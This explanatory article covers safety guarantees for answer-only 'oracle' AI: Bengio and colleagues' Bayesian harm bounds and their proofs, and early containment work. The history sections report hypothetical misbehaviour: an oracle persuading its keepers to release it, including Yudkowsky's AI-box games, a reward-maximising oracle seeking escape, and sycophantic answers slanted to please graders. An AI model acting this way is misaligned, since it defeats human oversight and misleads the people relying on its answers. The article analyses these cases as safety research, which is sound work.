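# Safety guarantees for AI systems that only answer questions

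## What an answer-only system is and what a guarantee would have to say

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It affects the world only when somebody acts on its answers. An agent takes actions itself, such as sending messages, spending money or running programs, usually over many steps and toward some goal. Proponents of oracles hope that most of the danger people expect from very capable AI comes from AI taking actions, so that a system that only answers questions would avoid much of the risk while keeping much of the benefit.

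A safety guarantee is a checkable proof that a specific harm is improbable under stated assumptions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives upper limits on the probability that a proposed action does harm, which a machine could in principle compute from data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a certain way of training a question-answering system is unlikely to produce one that steers the world through its answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads both papers, but they address different dangers and use different kinds of probability, so treating them as one result would overstate what the theorems prove.

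"Answer-only" describes a component, which can be part of a larger system that acts. For example, an oracle whose replies feed straight into a trading program is part of a system that trades. The 2026 paper calls the surrounding code a scaffold. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers only the predictor, and they accept that the whole system may behave as an agent even when the predictor inside it does not.

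### Where the idea came from

According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a long early study he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, concludes that an oracle is probably safer than an AI free to act, but still dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs" but "not particularly safe".

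The case that an oracle is safer than an autonomous AI rests partly on hardware. A sealed machine with no manipulators or factory cannot build its way out, so its main means of escape is persuasion. The case rests more on how little the designers have to specify. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and utilitarians would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each group would write in its own values, but all would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Using the length of the description as a rough measure of difficulty, the companion paper rates a safe oracle as many orders of magnitude less difficult than a safe agent. This is a good argument that a safe oracle is easier to describe, but a weaker argument that meeting the description prevents harm, since an accurate answer can also be harmful.

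Most of the worries are about persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in conversations with five volunteers, who would each earn ten dollars by refusing to let him out. Three let him out. Five games at those stakes are weak evidence of how trained staff with rules to follow would behave, but they do show that an ordinary human can succeed by argument alone. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds less obvious dangers, such as a brilliant invention with a hidden flaw, or an economy so dependent on the oracle that nobody dares switch it off, which could happen even if the oracle had no bad intentions.

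These early discussions mostly picture the oracle as a confined agent. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) adopts this picture as a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Its oracle maximises reward, at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release earns the highest possible reward, so the oracle chooses such an output. Yudkowsky went further and argued that every oracle would be such an agent. In LessWrong's summary of his argument, finding the few correct beliefs among many wrong ones is already a search with a goal, and more computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might decide to turn everything outside its box into computers.

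The doubtful step in that argument is the one from selecting beliefs to selecting actions. A procedure can choose answers by how well they fit a fixed body of data without ever comparing plans for acquiring hardware. It is not yet known whether training can limit a very capable system to choosing answers this way, and the 2026 proposal in effect depends on this being possible. It would train the system so that it probably never develops preferences, whereas earlier proposals tried to contain a system that already had them.

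### Four routes from an answer to a harm

Suppose a clinic asks an oracle whether a new drug causes severe reactions.

The oracle can make an honest mistake. For example, if its data cover twenty patients and none of them reacted, it may report a low risk that later patients disprove. The harm bounds in the 2024 paper address this kind of error. Roughly, they replace the system's best estimate of the danger with the estimate from the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence. The 2026 theorem does not address it, because Bengio and colleagues place harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside their scope.

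The oracle can also choose an answer for its effect on the reader, even if nobody intends it to. Training on human approval rewards a system for how its answers affect the person grading them, and a reassuring reply about the drug may earn more approval than an accurate one. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, is a familiar, mild case. An extreme case is an oracle that persuades people to let it out of the box. Consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what the system's released answers bring about, aims to prevent this kind of influence. So do Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs, one of which rewards the oracle only for answers nobody reads, while the other lets it choose only from a short list of answers already judged safe. A harm bound is little help here if the system that computes it is also slanting its answers to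 influence the reader.

An accurate answer can make matters worse when the person asking means harm, such as a poisoner who asks which dose brings on the reaction. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee, but they give it as a reason not to release raw predictions and to place a rejection rule between the predictions and the user. A rejection rule (also called a guardrail) withholds an answer, or blocks an action, when the estimated risk passes a threshold. It can stop misuse that meets the designers' definition of harm and that the system can foresee from the context of the question. In principle, a harm bound covers such misuse because it limits the probability of a harmful outcome whatever its cause, but only if the hypotheses behind it describe what people do with answers. The 2026 paper leaves aside the further difficulty of questions crafted to deceive the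 system.

Finally, an answer can change the event it describes. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a published profit forecast influences investors and customers, so a company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned without the forecast plus 60 percent of what the oracle predicted. A company that would have earned 6 receives a forecast of 6 and then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast would have been correct if nobody had read it. This is called performative prediction, and the usual remedy is to look for a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have reacted to it. The 2026 design is meant to release forecasts of that kind. There may be none or several, and if there are several, requiring honesty is not enough to determine which one to release.

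### The Bayesian vocabulary

The formal guarantees borrow their terms from Bayesian statistics, and the clinic's question is enough to introduce them. A hypothesis is a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise (the 2024 paper says "theory"). Take two. Under "rare", each patient has a 1 percent chance of a severe reaction; under "common", the chance is 10 percent. The prior is the weight each hypothesis carries before any data come in, here one half each. The posterior is the weight afterwards. Bayes' rule gives it: multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what was in fact observed, then rescale so that the weights sum to one. For a hypothesis h and data D,

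P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses).

Twenty patients take the drug and none reacts.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of no reaction in 20 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (1%) | 0.50 | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 | 0.409 | 0.87 |
| Common (10%) | 0.50 | 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.13 |

When asked for the risk to the next patient, the system averages over its hypotheses and answers 0.87 × 1% + 0.13 × 10%, or about 2.2%. If the "common" hypothesis is true, the real risk is 10%, more than four times the answer. The system correctly reported what the evidence supports, but the evidence was thin. A harm bound has to cover the gap between the averaged answer and the truth.

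A harm event is a yes-or-no outcome, chosen by the designers, whose probability they want to keep low, such as "the next patient has a severe reaction". The 2024 paper allows almost any binary outcome, but choosing a good one is harder. The 2026 paper treats the choice as a normative one for people to make, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their scheme can work with a less robust definition because it uses the definition only in the rejection rule and the safety analysis.

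Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis, the one that generated the data, is among those considered and has nonzero prior weight. Suppose the drug harms 30 percent of patients. With enough patients, the posterior would settle on "common", the nearer of the two wrong hypotheses, and even the most pessimistic hypothesis on the list would understate the danger threefold. The 2026 paper defends the assumption by considering an enormous number of hypotheses. These are causal models written as computer programs of unrestricted length, which should be able to express every known scientific model. But a prior spread over so many programs may give the true one very little weight, and some harm bounds become more cautious as that weight shrinks.

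The table also relied on the patients' data being i.i.d., meaning that observations are drawn independently from one distribution that does not change. Multiplying twenty identical factors is valid only under that assumption. If an encouraging early answer leads the clinic to try the drug on frailer people, the later patients come from a different population, and the oracle's answer has changed what it learns next. A hypothesis must then describe whole sequences of observations, each depending on the ones before. Bengio and colleagues treat the two cases separately and call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic, even though it gives the tighter bound.

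### Three meanings of "safe with high probability"

A probability always refers to something that could have turned out differently. For each guarantee, it helps to ask what one would have to repeat to see the stated frequency.

One answer is that the probability is over the draw of the data. Suppose "common" is true and many clinics each test twenty patients. About 12 percent of the clinics will see no reaction and end up with posteriors that favour the wrong hypothesis by nearly seven to one, while the other 88 percent will see at least one reaction and favour the right hypothesis. In the 2024 paper's bound, which holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", δ is the same kind of failure rate, the chance of drawing a data set so unrepresentative that the bound fails. Each clinic has only one data set and cannot tell from it whether the draw was unlucky.

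The chance of harm from an answer is the probability that the harm event follows its release, given the true hypothesis and the data. If the clinic hears "go ahead" and "common" is true, that chance is 10 percent for the next patient. A harm bound limits this probability. Under the 2024 guarantee, the true chance of harm from the action is no higher than the computed bound, except in a fraction δ of possible data sets. If δ is 5 percent and the rejection rule passes only actions with a bound of 1 percent or less, the overall chance of harm from one such action is at most 6 percent, which is 5 percent for data sets where the bound fails plus 1 percent for harm when it holds.

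These two risks accumulate differently. In the version for dependent data, the 5 percent risk covers every time step at once, so the system incurs it only once however long it runs, while the risk from a release recurs with every release. For a harsher case, Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions in a row, each with a 10 percent chance of harm, have about a 93 percent chance of causing harm at least once. A per-answer limit that sounds strict can therefore permit a great deal of harm over a long deployment. So the 2026 paper sets one threshold for a single answer and another for the whole deployment, both measured against a system that stays silent.

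The remaining possibility is to repeat the training. A neural network starts from random settings and sees its data in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe on the same data give two different systems. The 2026 theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if its answers, even with the rejection rule in place, make the harm event more likely than if it never answered, by more than the designers allow. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, a developer who trains a single system takes that chance once. Adding a million users or running the system for another year does not repeat the chance, because the trained system stays the same.

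The 2026 theorem also uses a different standard for harm. The 2024 bounds concern the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues judge a predictor against the posterior, that is, by what the prior and the available data support. By that standard, a network that gives the clinic an answer of 2.2 percent has made no error, even if one patient in ten is going to react. The two results therefore combine into a single guarantee only with the further premise that the posterior reflects the hazard. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

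## Bounding harm when the data are independent

The clinic's oracle estimated the risk at 2.2 percent when it might have been 10 percent, because the oracle averaged over its hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues explain the problem with such averages by describing a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the available data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which, and the committee must judge whether a proposed action is safe.

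Averaging the members' estimates weights them equally, which works as long as the correct member agrees with the majority. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 60 percent. The average is 6.9 percent, so a rule that rejects actions above 10 percent would allow this one. If the tenth member is right, the action will do harm more often than not. The committee could instead use the highest estimate, which cannot be below the true risk because one of the members has the correct theory.

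Always taking the highest estimate of harm is too cautious, because a large set of hypotheses will nearly always include one that predicts disaster whatever the action. Hypotheses also differ in how well they fit the data. The 2024 paper therefore adjusts each hypothesis's estimate of harm for its plausibility, as measured by its posterior weight.

### The bound and its proof

The set of hypotheses must be countable, meaning that they can be listed, even if the list never ends. Each hypothesis is a different probability distribution over observations. The true hypothesis h* is in the set and has prior weight above zero, and the observations are i.i.d. draws from it. For a proposed action x, each hypothesis h also gives a probability of harm, P(harm | x, h, D_t), where D_t is the first t observations. If an observation records a situation, an action and what followed, one can compute this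 probability under h by multiplying the chance of reaching each possible next situation by the chance that it counts as harmful, then adding up the results.

Proposition 3.1, in the numbering of the version published in 2025, concerns the posterior alone. With probability one,

P(h* | D_t) → 1 and P(h | D_t) → 0 for every other h, as t grows,

and there is a finite number N such that h* has the greatest posterior weight at every t ≥ N.

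The clinic's two hypotheses show why. Suppose "common" (a 10 percent reaction rate) is true. Each patient without a reaction multiplies the odds in favour of "rare" (1 percent) by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each patient with a reaction divides them by 10. On average, nine patients in ten shift the odds slightly toward the wrong hypothesis, and the tenth shifts them much further toward the right one. On a logarithmic scale, the average shift toward the truth is 0.1 × ln 10 − 0.9 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.144 per patient. This average is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two hypotheses. It measures how badly a wrong hypothesis predicts data from the true one, and it is above zero whenever the two distributions differ. The log odds therefore fluctuate at random but drift toward the truth. Starting from even odds, the average log odds after about 32 patients correspond to 100 to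 1 in favour of "common".

With infinitely many rivals this argument is not enough, since each rival could fall behind while some new one always led. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior. The posterior weight of any given hypothesis is then a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its value now. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. An endless run of observations also reveals the long-run frequency of every event, which identifies the distribution, so the limit is 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others. This result can fail only on a set of hypotheses whose total prior weight is zero. On a countable list, a hypothesis with positive weight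 cannot belong to such a set, so the result holds for h*. Once the weight of h* stays above one half, no rival can match it, which gives N.

Proposition 3.3 turns this into a harm bound. Call h̃ the cautious hypothesis, the one that maximises

P(h | D_t) × P(harm | x, h, D_t).

Then, for every t ≥ N,

P(harm | x, h*, D_t) ≤ P(harm | x, h̃, D_t).

The right-hand side involves only the posterior and the hypotheses' own predictions, so computing it does not require knowing which hypothesis is true. The proof is one line, which Lemma 3.2 gives for any bounded, non-negative quantity f that depends on the hypothesis and the data:

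P(h* | D_t) × f(h̃) ≥ P(h̃ | D_t) × f(h̃) ≥ P(h* | D_t) × f(h*).

The left inequality holds because h* has the greatest weight, and the right one holds because h̃ maximises the product. Dividing by the weight of h* gives f(h̃) ≥ f(h*). The proposition follows by taking f to be the probability of harm. Since N depends only on the posterior weights, the same N works for every action and every question.

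The bound also becomes exact in the long run, provided the true risk is not zero. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight w and predicts harm with probability p. Its rivals share the remaining weight, so none of them can have a product of weight and harm probability above 1 − w. The rule must therefore choose the true hypothesis once wp exceeds 1 − w. For a true risk of 1 percent, this happens when w passes about 99 percent.

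### A bound that fails before N

Suppose three hypotheses remain in play.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average prediction is 10.2 percent. The cautious rule picks B and gives a bound of 20 percent, which is valid if A or B is true. If C is true, the real chance of harm is 90 percent and the bound fails. This does not contradict the proposition. If C is true, N has not been reached, because C does not have the greatest weight.

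The reported figure in this example is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Moving one percentage point of weight from A to C raises C's product to 0.054, above B's, and the reported figure jumps from 20 to 90 percent. Under the original weights, C's product is smaller than B's, so C's predicted harm can be at most five times the reported figure, where five is the ratio of B's weight to C's. The bound for dependent data builds on a similar comparison.

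Nobody can tell when N has been reached, because N is the point from which the true hypothesis leads for good, and that depends on which hypothesis is true and on future observations. More data can also make the bound worse for a while. After twenty patients without a reaction, the clinic's products are about 0.9 percent for "rare" and 1.3 percent for "common", so the rule picks "common" and reports 10 percent, compared with 2.2 percent from the average. After twenty-five such patients, "rare" leads by nearly 11 to 1, which outweighs the tenfold difference in predicted harm, and the rule reports 1 percent. If "common" is true, about 7 percent of clinics will see twenty-five patients without a reaction and receive a bound ten times too low.

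The bound eventually holds with probability one, but it gives no assurance on any particular day. A convergence rate would help, and Bengio and colleagues describe a way to get one. The log odds between the truth and a rival change by independent steps. If the variance of those steps is finite and has a common upper limit across all rivals, the central limit theorem gives a rate. Proposition 3.1 doesn't make these assumptions, so it gives no rate.

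For the clinic's two hypotheses, a standard calculation shows that after 300 patients the wrong one has less than a 2.5 percent chance of ever matching the right one's weight again. The number of patients needed depends heavily on which other hypotheses are on the list. Telling a reaction rate of 10 percent from one of 11 percent at average odds of 100 to 1 takes nearly 9,000 patients, but confusing the two would do little damage because they predict almost the same harm. A low prior weight on the true hypothesis is a more serious problem. If hypotheses are computer programs and each extra bit of length halves the prior, a true program 1,000 bits longer than its rival starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight. At the clinic's average rate of 0.144 per patient, it would need about 4,800 patients just to reach equal weight.

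### Distinct hypotheses on a countable list

The hypotheses must differ in what they predict about the *observations*, and failing to meet this requirement can matter for safety. Suppose one hypothesis is that the drug damages the heart after ten years, another is that it does not, and the clinic follows its patients for one year. Both hypotheses give every possible record the same probability, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however many patients enrol. If the dangerous hypothesis is true but starts with the smaller weight, its weight always stays smaller, so there is no N.

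Requiring countably many hypotheses excludes more familiar models. If the reaction rate can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact rate a weight of zero, so a result that holds for almost every rate need not hold for a particular one. Miller describes an extreme case that critics of Doob's theorem have used, in which a prior puts all its weight on a single value. This prior satisfies the theorem, yet the posterior is wrong if the true value is any other. With finitely many parameters, a sensible prior makes the exceptions negligible in total, but the theorem does not show whether a particular value is among them. Bengio and colleagues note that, under extra smoothness conditions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior narrows around the true value roughly in proportion to 1/√t.

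With infinitely many parameters, the exceptions can form a very large set even when the prior looks reasonable. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), such examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods could not be trusted to find the truth in these models, although Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem and later ones gave conditions under which they can. A system whose hypotheses are computer programs avoids this difficulty because programs are finite strings, which can be listed. This requires the true hypothesis to be a program too.

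### Independent observations

Independence would fail for the clinic if an early answer led it to treat frailer patients. The assumption is just as restrictive for an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that it requires the mix of situations in the data to stay fixed, while an agent that learns will go to different places and try different things.

Without independence, a true hypothesis on the list may never come to dominate. In the paper's counterexample, two hypotheses disagree about the first observation and agree that everything afterwards is a fair coin flip. If the first observation happens to favour the wrong hypothesis, the true one loses weight and no later evidence can restore it. The paper's bound for dependent data therefore does not rely on convergence and only limits how far the true hypothesis's weight is likely to fall.

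### When the true hypothesis is missing

Realizability is the hardest premise to defend, and Bengio and colleagues give an example in Remark B.1 of what happens without it. A coin is fair, but the prior gives the fair coin no weight. It puts half its weight on a coin that lands heads with probability p, above one half, and half on a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − p. The flips are independent, so only realizability fails. Each head raises the log odds in favour of the first coin by ln(p/(1 − p)), and each tail lowers them by the same amount. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the log odds form a random walk with no drift. The posterior therefore swings between the two coins forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

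Suppose p is 0.9 and the harm event is that the next flip lands heads, which has a true probability of 50 percent. The cautious rule's bound on harm is then either 90 percent, which is safe, or 10 percent, which is unsafe because it is below the true probability. The rule reports 10 percent whenever tails lead by two or more, and the chance of that after 100 flips is about 46 percent. The posterior would give little sign of the error, because a lead of ten flips is common by then and puts the odds at about 3.5 billion to one in favour of one wrong hypothesis over the other.

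When the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior can still concentrate near the best of them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves this for very large models, where the best hypotheses are those with the lowest relative entropy to the truth, meaning those that predict the data best. The two biased coins tie on this measure, which is why the posterior can shift back and forth between them. The result needs extra conditions, however. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) constructs examples in which the posterior fails to concentrate around the best hypothesis even though the prior gives weight to hypotheses that predict almost as well.

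Bengio and colleagues state no harm bound for this case, and there is good reason to doubt that a useful one follows. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts all the data, but safety may depend on one rare part of it. Suppose an antibiotic clears an infection in 60 percent of patients and, independently, causes a severe reaction in 2 percent. The oracle has two hypotheses with equal priors. The first has the correct cure rate but puts severe reactions at 0.1 percent, while the second has the correct reaction rate but puts cures at 40 percent. Their relative entropies to the truth are about 0.041 and 0.081, so the posterior moves toward the first, which understates the danger. The cautious rule initially reports the correct 2 percent. After about 75 patients, on average, the evidence about cures outweighs the twentyfold difference in predicted harm, and the reported risk falls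 to 0.1 percent. As more data arrive, the posterior concentrates further on that figure.

The results on the closest hypothesis also assume that the data do not depend on the system's beliefs. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) examines systems that choose actions by sampling from their posterior and then learn from the results. If its set of hypotheses is wrong, such a system may settle on a correct model or an incorrect one, end up by chance in one of several beliefs that produce their own supporting evidence, or never settle.

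A forum critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, concludes that the harm bound has "no graceful degradation" when realizability fails. This is true of the theorem, which then gives no bound, though the posterior may still be reasonable. The critique also calls the guarantee circular because checking realizability would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. This overstates the problem, since including the true hypothesis in a list is much easier than identifying it. A list of all computer programs contains every computable hypothesis, and nobody has to inspect them. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, accordingly describes the assumption as a "sufficiently broad prior".

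But a broader set of hypotheses helps only if it includes the true one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this on regression problems where only four input variables mattered and the system could choose among models with up to 50 or up to 100 variables. When the true hypothesis was included, the larger set did no harm. When it was missing, standard Bayesian inference made inaccurate and overconfident predictions, and it needed far more data to recover with 100 variables than with 50. They acknowledge that they chose a nasty setup, with about half the data points identical and nearly uninformative. Their remedy gives each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does. It did slightly worse than the standard method when the true hypothesis was included and far better when it was missing.

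Bengio and colleagues list a different approach among their open problems. People who worry about a risky decision think of partial explanations for how it could go wrong, without first explaining the whole world. A bound that worked with such partial explanations might not need a single hypothesis that is right about everything, but nobody has yet derived such a bound.

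## Bounding harm when the data are not independent

When the oracle's answers influence which patients the clinic sees, each hypothesis has to describe that influence too. For example, the hypothesis "common" might become "10 percent of ordinary patients react and 20 percent of frail ones do, and the clinic enrols more frail patients after an encouraging answer".

Bengio and colleagues still assume realizability and a countable list of hypotheses, but they no longer assume that the data are independent or that the hypotheses differ in what they predict. The true hypothesis h* may then never dominate, but it is unlikely to lose nearly all of its weight. This is enough for a harm bound that holds from the first observation, with no unknown waiting time N.

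### A floor under the weight of the true hypothesis

Let W_t = 1 ÷ P(h* | D_t), the inverse of the posterior weight on the true hypothesis h* after t observations. A large W_t means the true hypothesis currently looks implausible. Lemma 4.1 states that if the data come from h*, the expected value of W after the next observation is never higher than its current value.

To see why, let M(z) be the probability of a possible next observation z, averaged over all the hypotheses by posterior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of h* by P(z | h*, D_t) ÷ M(z), so it multiplies W by the inverse of that ratio:

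W_{t+1} = W_t × M(z) ÷ P(z | h*, D_t).

The expected value comes from multiplying each possible result by its true probability, P(z | h*, D_t), and adding up. That probability cancels the denominator, which leaves

E[W_{t+1} | D_t] = W_t × (the sum of M(z) over every z that h* allows) ≤ W_t.

The sum is at most 1 because M is a probability distribution. It is below 1 only when other hypotheses allow something that h* rules out. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises in expectation a supermartingale. The argument does not require independent data, because each step conditions on everything observed so far.

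The original clinic example shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose "common" is true and starts at even odds, so W is 2. The next patient has a 10 percent chance of reacting. If the patient reacts, the weight of "common" rises to 0.909 and W falls to 1.1. If the patient does not react, the weight falls to 0.476 and W rises to 2.1. The expected value of W is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 2.0, the same as before.

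Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Suppose an investor buys a share at the starting price and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times that amount. The price cannot go below zero, so the investor can lose only what they paid. If the chance of a twentyfold rise were greater than 1 in 20, the expected proceeds would exceed the purchase price. Since nobody can expect to profit from this stock, the chance is at most 1 in 20.

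The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, which according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) goes back to work by Jean Ville in 1939. Under this inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The better-known Markov inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity is far above its mean at one moment. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) explains that Ville's inequality covers all moments at once.

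W starts at 1 ÷ P(h*), so a rise by a factor of 1/δ means that the posterior on h* has fallen to δ times its prior. This gives Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(h* | D_t) ≥ δ × P(h*) for every t.

No proof could raise this floor in general. Bengio and colleagues show this with a version of their earlier counterexample in which only the first observation is informative, with probability δ under h* and probability 1 under the only rival. When that observation occurs, the weight of h* drops to roughly δ times its prior, provided the prior was small, and the later coin flips leave it there. In the clinic example, the weight falls below the floor less often than the bound allows. With δ at 5 percent, the floor for "common" is 0.025, and its weight would ever drop below that in about 2.4 percent of clinics.

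### From the floor to a harm bound

Proposition 4.3 uses the floor directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and for every action x,

P(harm | x, h*, D_t) ≤ [the largest value of P(h | D_t) × P(harm | x, h, D_t) over all h] ÷ (δ × P(h*)).

The bound follows from setting h = h*. The weight of h* is at least δ × P(h*), so the right-hand side is then at least the true probability of harm, and maximising over all hypotheses can only increase it. The bound for independent data is the probability of harm predicted by the hypothesis that maximises the same product. Here the bound is the maximum product divided by δ × P(h*), and it can be enormous.

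A better bound uses the posterior weights only to decide which hypotheses to include. With the hypotheses ranked from highest weight to lowest, a hypothesis belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a chosen number between 0 and 1. The top hypothesis always qualifies, and a smaller α lets in more of the others.

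Proposition 4.4 states that if α < δ × P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is in the plausible set at every time t. Combined weights never exceed 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α qualifies, and the floor keeps h* above α. Proposition 4.5 follows immediately. Under the same condition and with the same probability, for all times and actions,

P(harm | x, h*, D_t) ≤ the largest P(harm | x, h, D_t) among the hypotheses in the plausible set.

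Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and the designers choose δ = 0.05. The floor is then 0.0005, and α must be below it. Later, the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.02 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while every other hypothesis predicts harm with probability 0.001.

| Estimate of harm | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001 | about 0.02 |
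| Maximum over the plausible set | the true hypothesis qualifies, since 0.02 > 0.0005 | 0.9 |
| Weak bound (Proposition 4.3) | 0.02 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0005 | 36 |

A rule that rejects actions with more than a 5 percent probability of harm would allow this action if it used the average, although the action is very likely to do harm. The maximum gives the correct probability. The weak bound is 36, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

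The weak bound would also be useless for a safe action. If every hypothesis predicted harm with probability 0.001 and the leading one had a weight of 0.5, the weak bound would be 0.5 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0005 = 1, while the maximum over the plausible set would be 0.001. Multiplying by the weight and dividing by the floor scales the leading hypothesis's prediction up by a factor of 1,000, so the action could pass a 1 percent limit only if that prediction were below 1 in 100,000. The maximum avoids this inflation because it uses each prediction in the plausible set without scaling it.

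Using the maximum also corrects a failure of the bound for independent data. That bound fell to 1 percent after 25 patients without a reaction, even if "common" was true. With α just under 0.025, "common" stays in the plausible set and the reported risk stays at 10 percent until 39 patients in a row have no reaction. If "common" is true, this happens in 1.6 percent of clinics.

The bound also holds when hypotheses make identical predictions about the data, as the two about heart damage after ten years do. It requires only that the dangerous hypothesis stay in the set, even if it never becomes more probable than the harmless one. If the drug is harmless, the dangerous hypothesis will still remain in the set as a false alarm for as long as the data cannot refute it.

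The plausible set is always finite, because each new member contributes at least a share α of the running total. The total therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α) each time, and it cannot pass 1. When α is 0.0005, a top hypothesis with a weight of 0.5 limits the set to about 1,400 members, since the total can at most double. A top weight of 0.01 raises the limit to about 9,200. Finding the members is a separate problem, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be much harder than approximating the posterior.

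A simpler rule, which keeps only the hypotheses with a weight of at least α, is enough to prove the harm bound alone. There can never be more than 1/α such hypotheses, or 2,000 in this example. This set can be empty, but only if the floor has failed or an assumption is false.

### Pessimistic agents and cautious imitators

The argument comes from earlier work by Michael Cohen, who also co-authored the harm bounds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that selects its models of the world in order of posterior weight, highest first, until they cover a chosen fraction β of the total. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. Under an assumption about the models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never being the first to cause a given kind of unprecedented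 event, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally intractable.

Covering a fixed fraction of the weight is an inefficient way to keep the true hypothesis in the group. In the numerical example, a group that covers 95 percent of the weight could leave out a true hypothesis with 2 percent. To ensure that the group includes a hypothesis at the floor of 0.0005, β must be 99.95 percent. If a million rivals share the other 98 percent equally, a group that covers 99.95 percent contains nearly all of them, while the plausible set contains only the true hypothesis.

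*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the set based on α. Its goal was a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never resets, where each action changes the situations that come next. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the human to choose. Theorem 2 of the paper, which is Proposition 4.4 in another form, states that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α ÷ P(h*). The harm bound replaces the lowest probability of an action with the highest probability of harm.

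In the latest work in this line, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent averages over its models in the ordinary way instead of taking a maximum, but its prior allows for a loss far larger than any it will experience. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below. Suppose harm means receiving −1,000 from then on, while the best alternative is worth 1. The average risk of 1.9 percent in the numerical example then gives a value of about −18, so the agent hands over control. In this simplified case, the scheme amounts to rejecting any plan with an average risk above about 0.2 percent. Ebtekar and Cohen also consider the 2020 safety bound looser than theirs, because the 2020 bound depends on how complex the environment is.

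### The cost of keeping the truth in the set

To choose α, the designers must know roughly how much prior weight the true hypothesis has, although they don't know which hypothesis is true. Suppose they believe the weight is 0.01, so they set α at 0.0005 to limit the chance of failure to 5 percent. If the weight is really 0.001, the limit is 50 percent, and if it is 0.0005 or less, the theorem guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth, but they offer no general method for estimating that weight. They list the choice of α and realizability among the main weaknesses of their results.

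Reducing one of the two weaknesses makes the other worse. A broader list of hypotheses is more likely to include the truth, but it leaves less prior weight for each. Under the prior that halves with each extra bit of program length, a true program of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ at 5 percent, α must then be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁴.

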